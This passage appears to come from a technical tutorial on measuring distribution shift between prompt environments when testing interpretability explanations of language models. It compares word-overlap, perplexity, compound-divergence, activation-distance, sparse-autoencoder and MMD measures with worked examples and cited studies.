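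With the sentence from A as the reference, the version in which Mary gives has precisions of 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, and a BLEU of 0.76. The museum version has precisions of 10/13, 7/12, 5/11 and 4/10, and a BLEU of 0.53. Changing the giver does lower BLEU, but by less than the museum change.

Even this disappears when we compare whole sets. Suppose that set A contains every pair of names in both orders, including "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". Every run of up to four words in the set C sentence then occurs somewhere in A, so its BLEU against the whole of A is 1.0. The shortest run that separates the two sets is the six-word "John went to the store, Mary", which occurs in C but never in A, because in A the name before "went" is always the giver's.

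*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used BLEU to compare samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. The score averaged 0.49 between user groups, 0.24 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.16 between places. We can only interpret these values against a random-split baseline, the score between two random samples of the same prompts, which was 0.57. A researcher who took 1.0 as the value for no shift would see a large shift in every comparison, including the random one. The scores for user groups had a standard deviation of 0.24, so many of those pairs probably looked no more different than random samples. Language may also account for some of the shift between places, because one of the example prompts from Paris is in French even though the filter was meant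 to keep only English.

### Word frequencies

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs. If $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ are the frequencies of word $w$ in the two sets and $M(w)$ is their average, then

$$JS = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Comparing $P$ and $Q$ with their average avoids a problem with comparing them directly, which fails when a word in one set is missing from the other, as happens very often with small sets of prompts. The result is 0 when the word frequencies are the same and 1 when the sets share no words.

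The formula is a sum over words, so we can see how much each word contributes to the distance. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) turns these contributions into charts. In the museum example, the six words that differ contribute 1/26 each and the rest contribute nothing, so the distance is 0.23. A researcher who looked at the list of contributions would immediately see that none of the distance comes from the names.

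| Change to the sentence from A | Right answer | Jaccard overlap | BLEU | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "museum" and "a key" | Mary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Mary gives instead of John | John | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Sam joins, John and Mary give | Sam | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Which change is the largest depends on the measure. The change of giver is the smallest by every measure, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence falls to exactly 0 when each set includes both name orders.

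A change in a single cue word can also have little effect on a divergence computed over all the words. If someone adds "please" to half of the 13-word prompts in one environment and to none in the other, the total variation distance for that cue is 0.5, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word distributions is about 0.02. Altmann, Dias and Gerlach (2016), in *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts*, found that words in one range of frequencies dominate such divergences, so a cue outside that range hardly affects the total.

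Sampling error biases the estimate upwards. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the size of this bias. For two samples of $N$ words from a single distribution over $V$ words, the estimate averages roughly $V/(2.8N)$ instead of 0. With 10,000 words in each sample and a vocabulary of 1,000, that is about 0.036, which is larger than the distance produced by changing the giver. The formula assumes that words occur independently, which is false for templates, so a safer way to estimate the bias is to split one environment at random and measure the distance between the halves.

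### Perplexity under a model of the first set

Perplexity measures how surprising the second set is to a language model fitted to the first. For $n$ words $y_1,\dots,y_n$,

$$PPL = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\Big)$$

Unlike the other measures, perplexity takes the preceding words into account, so it can detect the change of giver. A model fitted to set A would learn that the second-named person always gives. Suppose that after "When Mary and John went to the store," it assigns "John" a probability of 0.99 and "Mary" 0.01. The set C sentence then has a perplexity 42% higher than the original, if the other words are equally likely in both. A model that uses only the last two or three words would not detect the change.

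Because perplexity averages over words, the signal weakens as prompts get longer. The same surprising word in a 200-word prompt raises perplexity by only 2.3%. A researcher who suspects that a particular word is a cue can avoid the averaging by comparing the surprisal of that word alone.

Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned language models on the first set and found that perplexity barely separated shifted prompts from random samples. Prompts from a different user group even had slightly lower perplexity than random ones (0.0075 against 0.0086), though these figures must be on another scale, because perplexity as defined here is never below 1. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that pretraining had already made the models familiar with most kinds of prompt. If so, a small model trained only on the first set would be more sensitive to the shift.

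### When shared words are the cue

In paraphrase detection, models have failed on changes that keep the same words. In QQP, a large dataset of question pairs, pairs with many words in common are usually paraphrases, so a model, or a rival explanation of that model, can score well by counting shared words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced 108,463 pairs in which high word overlap doesn't reliably indicate a paraphrase. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" have a Jaccard overlap of 1.0.

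Models trained on the older datasets scored below 40% on these pairs, but reached 85% after training that included such pairs. According to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), the language model BERT was right on about 91.3% of QQP but only 32.2% of the question pairs from PAWS. The PAWS score is below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task, which suggests that BERT was following the cue. New samples from QQP would not have revealed this because they preserve the cue.

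### Atoms and compounds

One remedy is to measure the structure of the prompts separately from their words. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) divides each example into atoms, which are its basic elements, and compounds, which are the ways those elements combine. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test questions could then be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?", which combine the same atoms in new ways.

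To compare two frequency distributions, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common:

$$C_\alpha(P\|Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Atom divergence is $D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}$, computed on the atoms, and compound divergence is $D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}$, computed on the compounds. $P$ is the training set and $Q$ the test set. The low exponent for compounds reflects the view that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often it occurs.

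Keysers and colleagues build the two sets with a greedy algorithm. It starts with both sets empty and adds examples to one or the other, each time choosing the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. It occasionally removes an example to avoid getting stuck. For the hardest splits, it maximizes $D_C$ while keeping $D_A$ at or below 0.02.

They applied this to 239,357 automatically generated questions, most of them about films, which a model had to translate into database queries. A random split had a compound divergence of 0.000, and the hardest splits reached about 0.7. Three kinds of neural network, trained from scratch for each split, averaged 97% to 99% accuracy on random splits and 15% to 19% on the hardest ones.

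Another of their splits shows that prompts built from new templates can still be very similar to the old ones. They replaced all names and properties with placeholders and made sure that no resulting question pattern occurred in both sets. The compound divergence was only 0.005, so the new patterns consisted of nearly the same combinations as the old ones.

In our example, the names, places, objects and the verb "gave" could be atoms, and "the first-named person gives" a compound. With both name orders in each set, A and C have an atom divergence of 0. If we count only the compounds that link position to giving, their compound divergence is 1. If those are only a tenth of the compounds we count, and the rest are equally frequent in A and C, the compound divergence drops to 0.1. The measure can detect word order, but only if the researcher includes it among the compounds and does not count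 too many unrelated ones.

The exponent of 0.1 is also a poor fit for invariance tests. Suppose the first-named person gives in 1% of prompts in one environment and all prompts in the other. "Copy the first name" would then be wrong on 1% of prompts in the first environment and 100% in the second, so comparing the two is about as strong a test as we could want. The compound divergence is only 0.37, because the compound occurs in the first environment too. With an exponent of 0.5 it would be 0.90.

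Several later datasets use modified versions of the method. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends it to non-synthetic data, requires only that every atom occur at least once in training, and swaps examples between the sets to raise the compound divergence. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) treats the 97 verbs and 300 nouns that label a video dataset as atoms, with $D_A$ below 0.02 and $D_C$ above 0.6. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses a simpler alternative, grading a split by the smallest number of attribute values that a test example shares with training examples.

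Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, consider compound divergence "too vague" as a general method. They kept the test set fixed and added new kinds of words and structures to the training set. This raised the compound divergence, but accuracy rose with it, from 0–3% to 60–90%, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96 in three experiments. This can happen because diluting a compound in the training set raises the divergence even if the test set stays the same. For example, if every test example uses a compound that makes up 10% of training, the divergence is 0.21, and diluting that compound to 1% raises it to 0.37. The objection applies to prompts too, so a researcher should report how often the cue occurs in each environment alongside any single distance.

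### Where word measures are enough

Word measures work well for finding prompt sets that are too similar. If most long n-grams in the second set also occur in the first, many of its prompts are copies or near-copies, and passing the test is weak evidence of invariance. To catch template leakage, where supposedly new prompts reuse an old template, we can replace names, places and objects with placeholders and look for identical strings across the two sets. For a claim that a circuit works with any name, we can measure the Jaccard overlap of the names alone, which should be 0 or close to it.

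Numbering the placeholders also captures word order. If we replace each name with "N1" or "N2" by order of first appearance, every prompt in A has "N2 gave" and every prompt in C has "N1 gave". Even a two-word n-gram then separates the sets, whichever names they contain. This method only works for cues the researcher has thought of in advance.

Apart from sampling error, word frequencies differ between environments only if the prompts do, so a distance clearly above the random-split baseline shows that something in the prompts changed. If the distance is 0, the cue may still have changed, because word frequencies don't capture every difference between prompts.

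None of these measures accounts for meaning. Seegmiller and Preum note that n-gram overlap may miss prompts that repeat the same content in other words. For example, "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed an apple to" describes almost the same event as the sentence from A, with the names in the same order, but its Jaccard overlap with that sentence is 0.44, lower than the museum version's.

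## Evidence from embedding and activation distances

To compare prompts by meaning, or by what the tested model computes from them, a researcher turns each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are. The choice of vectors can matter more than the choice of distance formula. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap between human and machine-written text. Every formula from one large family ranked the text generators in the same order, but some ways of making the vectors gave scores that did not show well-known trends.

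### From prompts to vectors

An embedding is a vector that represents a text. Embeddings can come from a sentence encoder, a separate model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It should place the sentence about Mary and John at the shop close to the original, which Jaccard overlap failed to do. But this training is a drawback when the cue is a surface feature. Adding "please" to a prompt barely changes its meaning, so a good sentence encoder would show almost no shift between two environments that differ only in that word.

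The alternative is to use the tested model's own activations. Like word frequencies, their distribution can differ between two environments only if the prompts do, as *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) points out. But different prompts can produce the same activations at a given layer and position, so matching activations there do not show that the prompts match. If the activations of a complete layer, at every position, have the same distribution in both environments, the model's outputs do too, because later layers compute the outputs from them. Matching distributions of sentence-encoder embeddings do not guarantee this.

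Averaging fixed word vectors takes less compute. GloVe, for example, assigns each word one vector regardless of context. The average does not depend on word order, which Pillutla and colleagues confirmed by shuffling the words of machine-written texts. Shuffling changed the scores based on GPT-2 embeddings but not those based on GloVe. The two kinds of embedding still ranked text generators almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.993. An embedding can therefore do well on a standard benchmark and still fail to detect a particular cue, such as word order.

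### Layer, token and pooling

A language model computes many activation vectors for a prompt rather than one. GPT-2 small splits the sentence from set A into 14 tokens (here, words and punctuation marks) and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each of 12 layers, for a total of 168 vectors.

The last token is a common choice because the model predicts the next word from it. But when sets A and C each contain both name orders, the distance at this token could be close to 0 both before the first layer and at the last layer, although the giver's position differs between the sets in every prompt. The last token is always "to", so before the first layer its vector is the same in every prompt of the same length. By the last layer, the vector mainly has to encode the predicted name, and Mary and John are each the right answer half of the time in both sets. The difference in the giver's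 position is more likely to show up in the middle layers. For a particular explanation, the natural choice is the activations that its components take as input.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, found that the effects of paraphrases and changes in meaning were most clearly separated in the middle to late layers of a Llama model. The last token's vector was less sensitive to both paraphrases and changes in meaning than mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens. Mean pooling can also dilute a local cue. If a cue shifts the activation of only one token by 1, it shifts the average by 0.07 in a 14-token prompt and by 0.005 in a 200-token prompt. When templates differ in length, it is better to match tokens by role, such as the second mention of the giver, than by position.

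### Five distances and how they fail

Let $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ be the mean vectors of the two environments. The simplest measure is the distance between them, $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|$. It misses any difference that doesn't change the mean. If an activation is always 0 in one environment and equally often +1 and −1 in the other, its mean is 0 in both, so it adds nothing to the distance.

Average cosine distance compares the directions of the vectors and disregards their lengths. For vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ from one environment and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ from the other, it is

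$$1-\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

The average cosine distance between vectors from two environments can be above 0 even when the environments have the same distribution. If the vectors in both point equally often in every direction, for example, the average is 1. We can only interpret the distance between environments by comparing it with the average distance within each one.

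Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the activations normally vary. With $\Sigma$ as their covariance matrix, it is

$$D_M=\sqrt{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_P-\mu_Q)}$$

Under Mahalanobis distance, a shift of 2 counts as 0.2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and as 2 in one with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is difficult to estimate. With 768 dimensions, the estimate has no inverse unless there are more than 768 prompts, and errors in the directions of least variance affect the distance most.

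The Mahalanobis distance also depends on which prompts are used to estimate $\Sigma$. The place never varies in set A, so a covariance matrix from A alone makes the change from store to park look enormous. Pooling the two environments makes it look small, because the shift inflates the variance we divide by. If both environments have variance 1 in some direction and their means are $\delta$ apart, the pooled variance is $1+\delta^2/4$ and the distance stays below 2 however large $\delta$ is. A covariance matrix from a broad sample of ordinary text avoids both problems.

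Fréchet distance also compares the spread of the two sets:

$$D_F^2=\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q-2\big(\Sigma_P^{1/2}\Sigma_Q\Sigma_P^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

In one dimension, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Raising the variance of an activation from 1 to 4, as in the linear example, gives a Fréchet distance of 1 and a Mahalanobis distance of 0. But the formula treats both sets as normal distributions. An activation that takes the values +1 and −1 equally often has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0.

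The approximation also gave wrong results on real text. Machine-written text tends to drift away from human writing as it gets longer, but Pillutla and colleagues report that the Fréchet distance between the two decreased with length.

MAUVE, the measure they recommend, drops the assumption of normality. It involves four steps:

1. Embed all the texts and sort the vectors into $k$ clusters.
2. Count how often each cluster occurs in each set, which gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$.
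3. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, form the mixture $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$ and calculate the Kullback-Leibler divergences of $P$ and $Q$ from it.
4. Plot $e^{-c\,KL(P\|R_\lambda)}$ against $e^{-c\,KL(Q\|R_\lambda)}$, where $c$ is a scaling constant, and take the area under the curve.

MAUVE is a similarity, so 1 means no difference between the cluster distributions. Its lowest value depends on the constant $c$. If two sets have no cluster in common, the score is $(c!)^2/(2c)!$ for whole-number $c$, which is 0.5 at $c=1$ and 0.004 at $c=5$. The original paper, *MAUVE* (2021), notes that the constant changes the score but not the order of the comparisons. A MAUVE score therefore means little without the constant and a random-split baseline. With both, it can work well on prompts. Seegmiller and Preum found that, among their measures, it best separated shifted user prompts from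 random samples.

The clusters limit what MAUVE can detect. If they group prompts by topic, and both environments cover each topic equally often, the score is 1 even if the name order is always reversed between them. Using more clusters would give finer distinctions but noisier counts. For a measure closely related to MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues prove that the error with $n$ samples and $k$ clusters is at most on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}+k/n+1/k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Balancing the two largest terms gives $k\approx n^{1/3}$, or about ten clusters for 1,000 prompts, which is probably too few to isolate a subtle cue. Kernel distances don't require clusters or an assumption of normality.

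### Rogue dimensions and massive activations

Another problem with cosine distance is that, in language models, a few dimensions can determine almost the entire result. The table shows this for hypothetical activations with two uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0. The first coordinate tracks punctuation and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second tracks who gives and has a standard deviation of 1.

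| Prompt | Activation | Cosine distance from the original | Whitened activation | Cosine distance after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Different punctuation | (2, 1) | 0.066 | (0.2, 1) | 0.17 |
| The other person gives | (10, −1) | 0.020 | (1, −1) | 1.00 |

In the raw activations, changing the punctuation looks like a bigger change than switching the giver. Whitening reverses the order. It subtracts the mean and rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated:

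$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

The Euclidean distance between whitened means is the Mahalanobis distance. Standardisation is a simpler version of whitening that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and leaves the correlations unchanged. Here whitening and standardisation are the same.

A few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between a real model's activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the activations of two random tokens. It was 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for two older kinds of word vector. Cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. Three of the 768 dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, accounted for 97% of the total. When they removed these three, the new cosine similarities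 explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance.

Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to 0 and measured how much the predicted word distribution changed. In the last layer of GPT-2, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had a negligible effect. Across the models they tested, rogue dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text. A raw cosine distance between two prompt sets could therefore mostly reflect differences in punctuation.

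Standardisation was the most reliable remedy tested, judged by how well the similarities of word pairs then matched human ratings. Subtracting the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also had very high variance. The effect of standardisation varies with the text. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports cosine scores from LLaMA2 before and after standardisation. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93 to 0.96 on three sets of sentences but only 0.65 on the fourth.

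Later research has concentrated on massive activations, individual values 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than is typical in their layer. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they can stay nearly constant across inputs. A constant that large pushes every cosine similarity towards 1. For example, the activation vectors (1000, 1) and (1000, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.999998, though their second coordinates are opposite. Subtracting the mean corrects this because the large value hardly varies.

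Massive activations remain common in current models and are only partly explained. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, after which they persist into later layers, and reports this pattern in models of different sizes and families. A raw distance measured before that layer is therefore not comparable with one measured after it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single input channel, in a fixed position for each model, controls whether massive activations appear. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, still describe their causes and consequences as "not yet well understood", and link them to a model's resistance to small adversarial changes in its input. Standardising the activations and leaving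 the first token out of any average is enough for measuring shift.

### Why distance over the whole space can mislead

Whitening gives every direction equal weight, but most directions may be irrelevant to the explanation and only add noise. Suppose the activations have 768 independent dimensions with variance 1, and we compare 100 prompts from each environment. If the environments have the same distribution, sampling error alone makes the squared distance between the two sample means 768 × (1/100 + 1/100), or 15.4, on average. A real shift of one standard deviation in the direction of the cue raises this average to 16.4. The shift would be easy to miss because the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across random samples. The same shift is much easier to detect along the cue's direction alone, where it is seven times its standard error of 0.14.

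Kashyap and colleagues give a related warning that simple geometric distances work poorly in high-dimensional spaces, where all distances look alike.

Irrelevant directions can also inflate the distance. Changing the setting of every prompt from a store to a park changes the activations that encode the place, and probably many related ones, but doesn't test whether the model copies the first name.

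### Measuring the shift in a named subspace

The targeted alternative is to measure the shift only in the directions that matter. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, then $U^\top h$ is the part of an activation $h$ that lies in their subspace. The Mahalanobis distance within that subspace is

$$D_U=\sqrt{(U^\top\Delta)^\top\,(U^\top\Sigma U)^{-1}\,(U^\top\Delta)},\qquad \Delta=\mu_P-\mu_Q$$

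With a single direction, this distance is the difference between the two average readings divided by their standard deviation. The matrix to invert has only as many rows as $U$ has columns, so a few dozen prompts can be enough to estimate it.

We need this number for two subspaces, one for the explanation and one for the cue. The explanation specifies the first. For a probe, it is the direction of the probe's weights, and for a circuit, it is the set of directions that its heads read. We have to estimate the second, and the obvious method is to average the activation differences between pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue. This fails if the differences cancel, for example because half of the pairs switch the giver from John to Mary and the other half from Mary to John.

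The method of Dasgupta and colleagues avoids the cancellation by using squared differences. They start from an anchor prompt and write some variants that keep its meaning and others that change it. For each kind of variant, they average the products $\Delta z\,\Delta z^\top$, where $\Delta z$ is the difference between the variant's activation and the anchor's, to get the matrices $S_{keep}$ and $S_{change}$. They then solve

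$$S_{change}\,v=\lambda\,(S_{keep}+\epsilon I)\,v$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the problem solvable. The solutions with the largest $\lambda$ are the directions in which changes of meaning move the activations most, relative to paraphrases. To find the subspace of a cue instead, we can build $S_{change}$ from prompts that alter only the cue and $S_{keep}$ from prompts that alter anything else.

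The ratio matters because a direction can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the cue. In the two-coordinate example, suppose switching the giver produces average squared differences of 16 and 4 in the two coordinates, and all other changes produce 64 and 0.04. The ratios are 0.25 and 100, so the method picks the second coordinate. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest overall variance, would pick the first.

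Dasgupta and colleagues tested their method on nine language models and 1,400 anchors. Each anchor had 20 paraphrases and 20 variants with a changed meaning, half for finding the directions and half for testing them. They took the difference between the average activations of two anchor groups and calculated what share of its squared length the chosen directions missed. At layer 8 of LLaMA, this share was 0.9% for their method and 89% for the same number of PCA directions. They also replaced the part of a prompt's activation that lay in the chosen subspace with the same part from another prompt. The predicted word distribution changed by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the model, when the other prompt was a paraphrase, and by 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a changed meaning.

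This is good evidence that the models use the subspace, but not that the subspace contains all the relevant information. Swapping the rest of the activation had about as large an effect for paraphrases as for changed meanings, and the researchers conclude that the rest probably still carries some meaning. A small shift in a cue's estimated subspace therefore does not prove that the cue has stayed the same. Each subspace also applies only to the prompts around one anchor, so a researcher should estimate the cue's directions again for a different template.

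How we interpret a pass depends on both shifts:

| Shift in the cue's subspace | Shift in the explanation's subspace | What a pass can show |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Very little, because neither the cue nor the proposed cause has moved |
| Small | Large | The explanation holds over a wider range, but the rival could pass too |
| Large | Small | The rival had a good chance of failing, and the environments overlap where the conditional test needs it |
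| Large | Large | The rival had a good chance of failing, but the conditional test may lack common support |

A probe's direction need not be perpendicular to the cue's. If the cosine between them is 0.6, moving the activations by 2 along the cue's direction changes the probe's reading by 1.2, even if the property it should detect is unchanged. The reading may then partly measure the cue. Researchers have also used the similarity between probe directions to predict whether a probe will transfer.

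### How far prompts lie from familiar data

Another approach is to check how unusual each environment is for the model. Vargas and colleagues examined a collection of tweets whose 1.6 million training examples came from a search for emoticons, while its 359 test examples came from searches for particular subjects. The two sets look alike to a reader. The researchers plotted two principal components of the final-layer activations from six language models, and the sets visibly separated in five of them. They describe the method as an ad hoc, qualitative check, since it has no threshold for what counts as a shift.

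Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, developed a numerical score. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, out of the thousands it has learned. Text unlike the training data should be harder to rebuild and should activate rarer features. Their energy score adds up both effects:

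$$F(h)=\frac{\|h-Dz\|^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $Dz$ is the rebuilt activation, $s$ the median error on the training data, $z_i$ the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ the share of training examples that activate it. A feature active on half of the training examples has weight 0, and one active on 1% has weight 4.6.

Suresh and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 25 million parameters on simple children's stories without typos, so that they could be confident which texts were unfamiliar to it. This is hard to judge for a model trained on most of the internet. The mean energy was 527.9 for clean stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half of the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

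They also compared the energy score with Mahalanobis distance and with the entropy of the model's predictions. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random altered story above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With typos in 20% of the words, the AUC was 0.82 for energy, 0.76 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for entropy. With typos in 80%, the AUCs were 0.999, 0.98 and 0.78, in the same order.

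Energy and Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.66 across the samples with 80% typos, but −0.07 with 20%. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference for a gross shift, but two reasonable measures can disagree completely about which prompts are unusual when the shift is mild. Mild shifts are also where we most need to know whether a test was informative. The choice of layer may also matter more for mild shifts. Any two layers gave nearly the same decisions about which texts were unfamiliar (a kappa of 0.87 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement), but Suresh and colleagues checked this only at 80% typos.

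The contrast was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model whose training data probably contained many typos. Its mean energy rose from 771.8 for clean stories to 858.9 for stories with 80% typos, and the two groups overlapped more than in the small model.

The energy score also measures how far each prompt is from the training data, whereas an invariance test depends on how far the environments are from each other. Two environments can be equally far from the training data in different directions. The sentences in A and C are equally ordinary English, so their energies are probably almost the same. It would make more sense to compare how often each feature is active in the two environments, which gives a total variation distance for each feature.

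### Circularity and the role of an external encoder

Using a model's activations both to define the environments and to test an explanation of that model can make the result circular. In the clearest case, a researcher includes prompts in the second environment only if they give a probe reading in the usual range, then reports that the probe's readings are stable, which the selection guaranteed. The problem is less obvious when the measured layer does not carry the cue. The activation distance is then close to 0, and the researcher may discard the environment as too similar, even though it could have exposed the rival explanation.

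Peters and colleagues' rule against sorting prompts by anything the target affects also applies here. If the target is an activation in a middle layer, any later-layer activations it influences cannot be used to define environments.

Overfitting is a related danger. When 100 prompts are drawn from each of two random halves of one environment, some direction in the 768-dimensional space almost always separates the two groups perfectly. Measuring the shift on the same prompts used to find the cue's direction will therefore show a large shift where none exists. Using separate prompts for the two steps, as Dasgupta and colleagues did, prevents this.

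An external encoder helps because its vectors do not depend on the model under test. A researcher can use it to fix the environments before measuring the shift in the model's activations. Pillutla and colleagues checked whether using a model's own embeddings biases a comparison in its favour. GPT-2's embeddings and those of Grover, a model trained to write news, both placed Grover's articles closer to real news, with a rank correlation of 0.971 between the two sets of scores. This agreement is reassuring for ranking texts, but it does not remove the circularity in an invariance test, where the same activations would determine both which prompts we compare and whether the explanation passes.

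The high correlation also suggests that language models represent text in similar ways, so an external encoder may miss the same cues as the tested model. When the cue is known, a label taken from the template, such as which person is the giver, is more independent of the tested model than any embedding.

If the embedding distance between the two environments is large but the activations at a layer barely differ, the model hardly distinguishes the environments there, and almost any explanation based on that layer will pass the invariance test. If the activations differ a lot but the embedding distance is small, the model is responding to something other than meaning, such as punctuation or a fixed phrase, which is a good place to look for the cue of a rival explanation.

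## Two-sample tests with maximum mean discrepancy and domain classifiers

Most of the distances so far measure a particular kind of difference, such as new words, a different mean or a wider spread. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and domain classifiers are more general. MMD compares how similar prompts are within each environment with how similar they are across environments. A domain classifier is trained to predict which environment a prompt came from. Both also provide a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

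### Kernels and mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features $\varphi(x)$ such that $k(x,y)$ is the dot product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(y)$. For the Gaussian kernel the list is infinite, but we never have to write it out.

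Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference in average value that any function from a restricted, smooth class can show between two distributions. (Total variation distance is the same kind of maximum, taken over all functions between 0 and 1.) They show that, for functions built from a kernel, this equals the distance between the average features of the two distributions. Expanding the square gives

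$$\text{MMD}^2=\|E[\varphi(x)]-E[\varphi(y)]\|^2=E[k(x,x')]-2E[k(x,y)]+E[k(y,y')]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the first environment, and $y$ and $y'$ from the second. The first and last terms are the average similarities within each environment, and the middle one is the average similarity across them.

The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. If the features are the coordinates of the vector, MMD is the distance between the means. A quadratic kernel also compares variances, but it cannot distinguish distributions that differ only in finer details of shape. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is 0 only if the distributions are identical, so it detects both of the differences that simpler distances missed earlier. At bandwidth 1, the squared MMD is 0.35 between an activation that is always 0 and one that is equally often +1 and −1, and 0.044 between the +1/−1 activation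 and a standard normal one.

With $m$ prompts from one environment and $n$ from the other, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each prompt to itself, which is always 1 and would inflate the result. For two samples of 100 from the same standard normal distribution, the true value is 0, but keeping those terms would give an average of 0.0085 at bandwidth 1. The unbiased estimate, which omits them, averages 0 when there is no shift, so it is often slightly negative.

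### Choosing the bandwidth

The estimate approaches 0 if $\sigma$ is close to 0, because every vector then resembles only itself, or if $\sigma$ is very large, because all vectors then look the same. Gretton and colleagues therefore set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. They call this a heuristic, and the best choice was an open question when they wrote.

The bandwidth has a large effect on the reported value. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by $\delta$, the squared MMD is

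$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+2}}\Big(1-e^{-\delta^2/(2\sigma^2+4)}\Big)$$

With $\delta=1$, this is 0.031 at a bandwidth of 0.1, 0.177 at 1 and 0.0097 at 10. All three values measure the same shift, so an MMD without its bandwidth is close to meaningless. Papers also define the bandwidth differently. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) divides the squared distance by $\sigma$ instead of $2\sigma^2$, so its bandwidth of 1 corresponds to 0.71 here.

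The sampling noise also changes with the bandwidth, so a low value does not by itself mean low power. At a bandwidth of 10, the kernel mostly compares means, which is enough for this shift.

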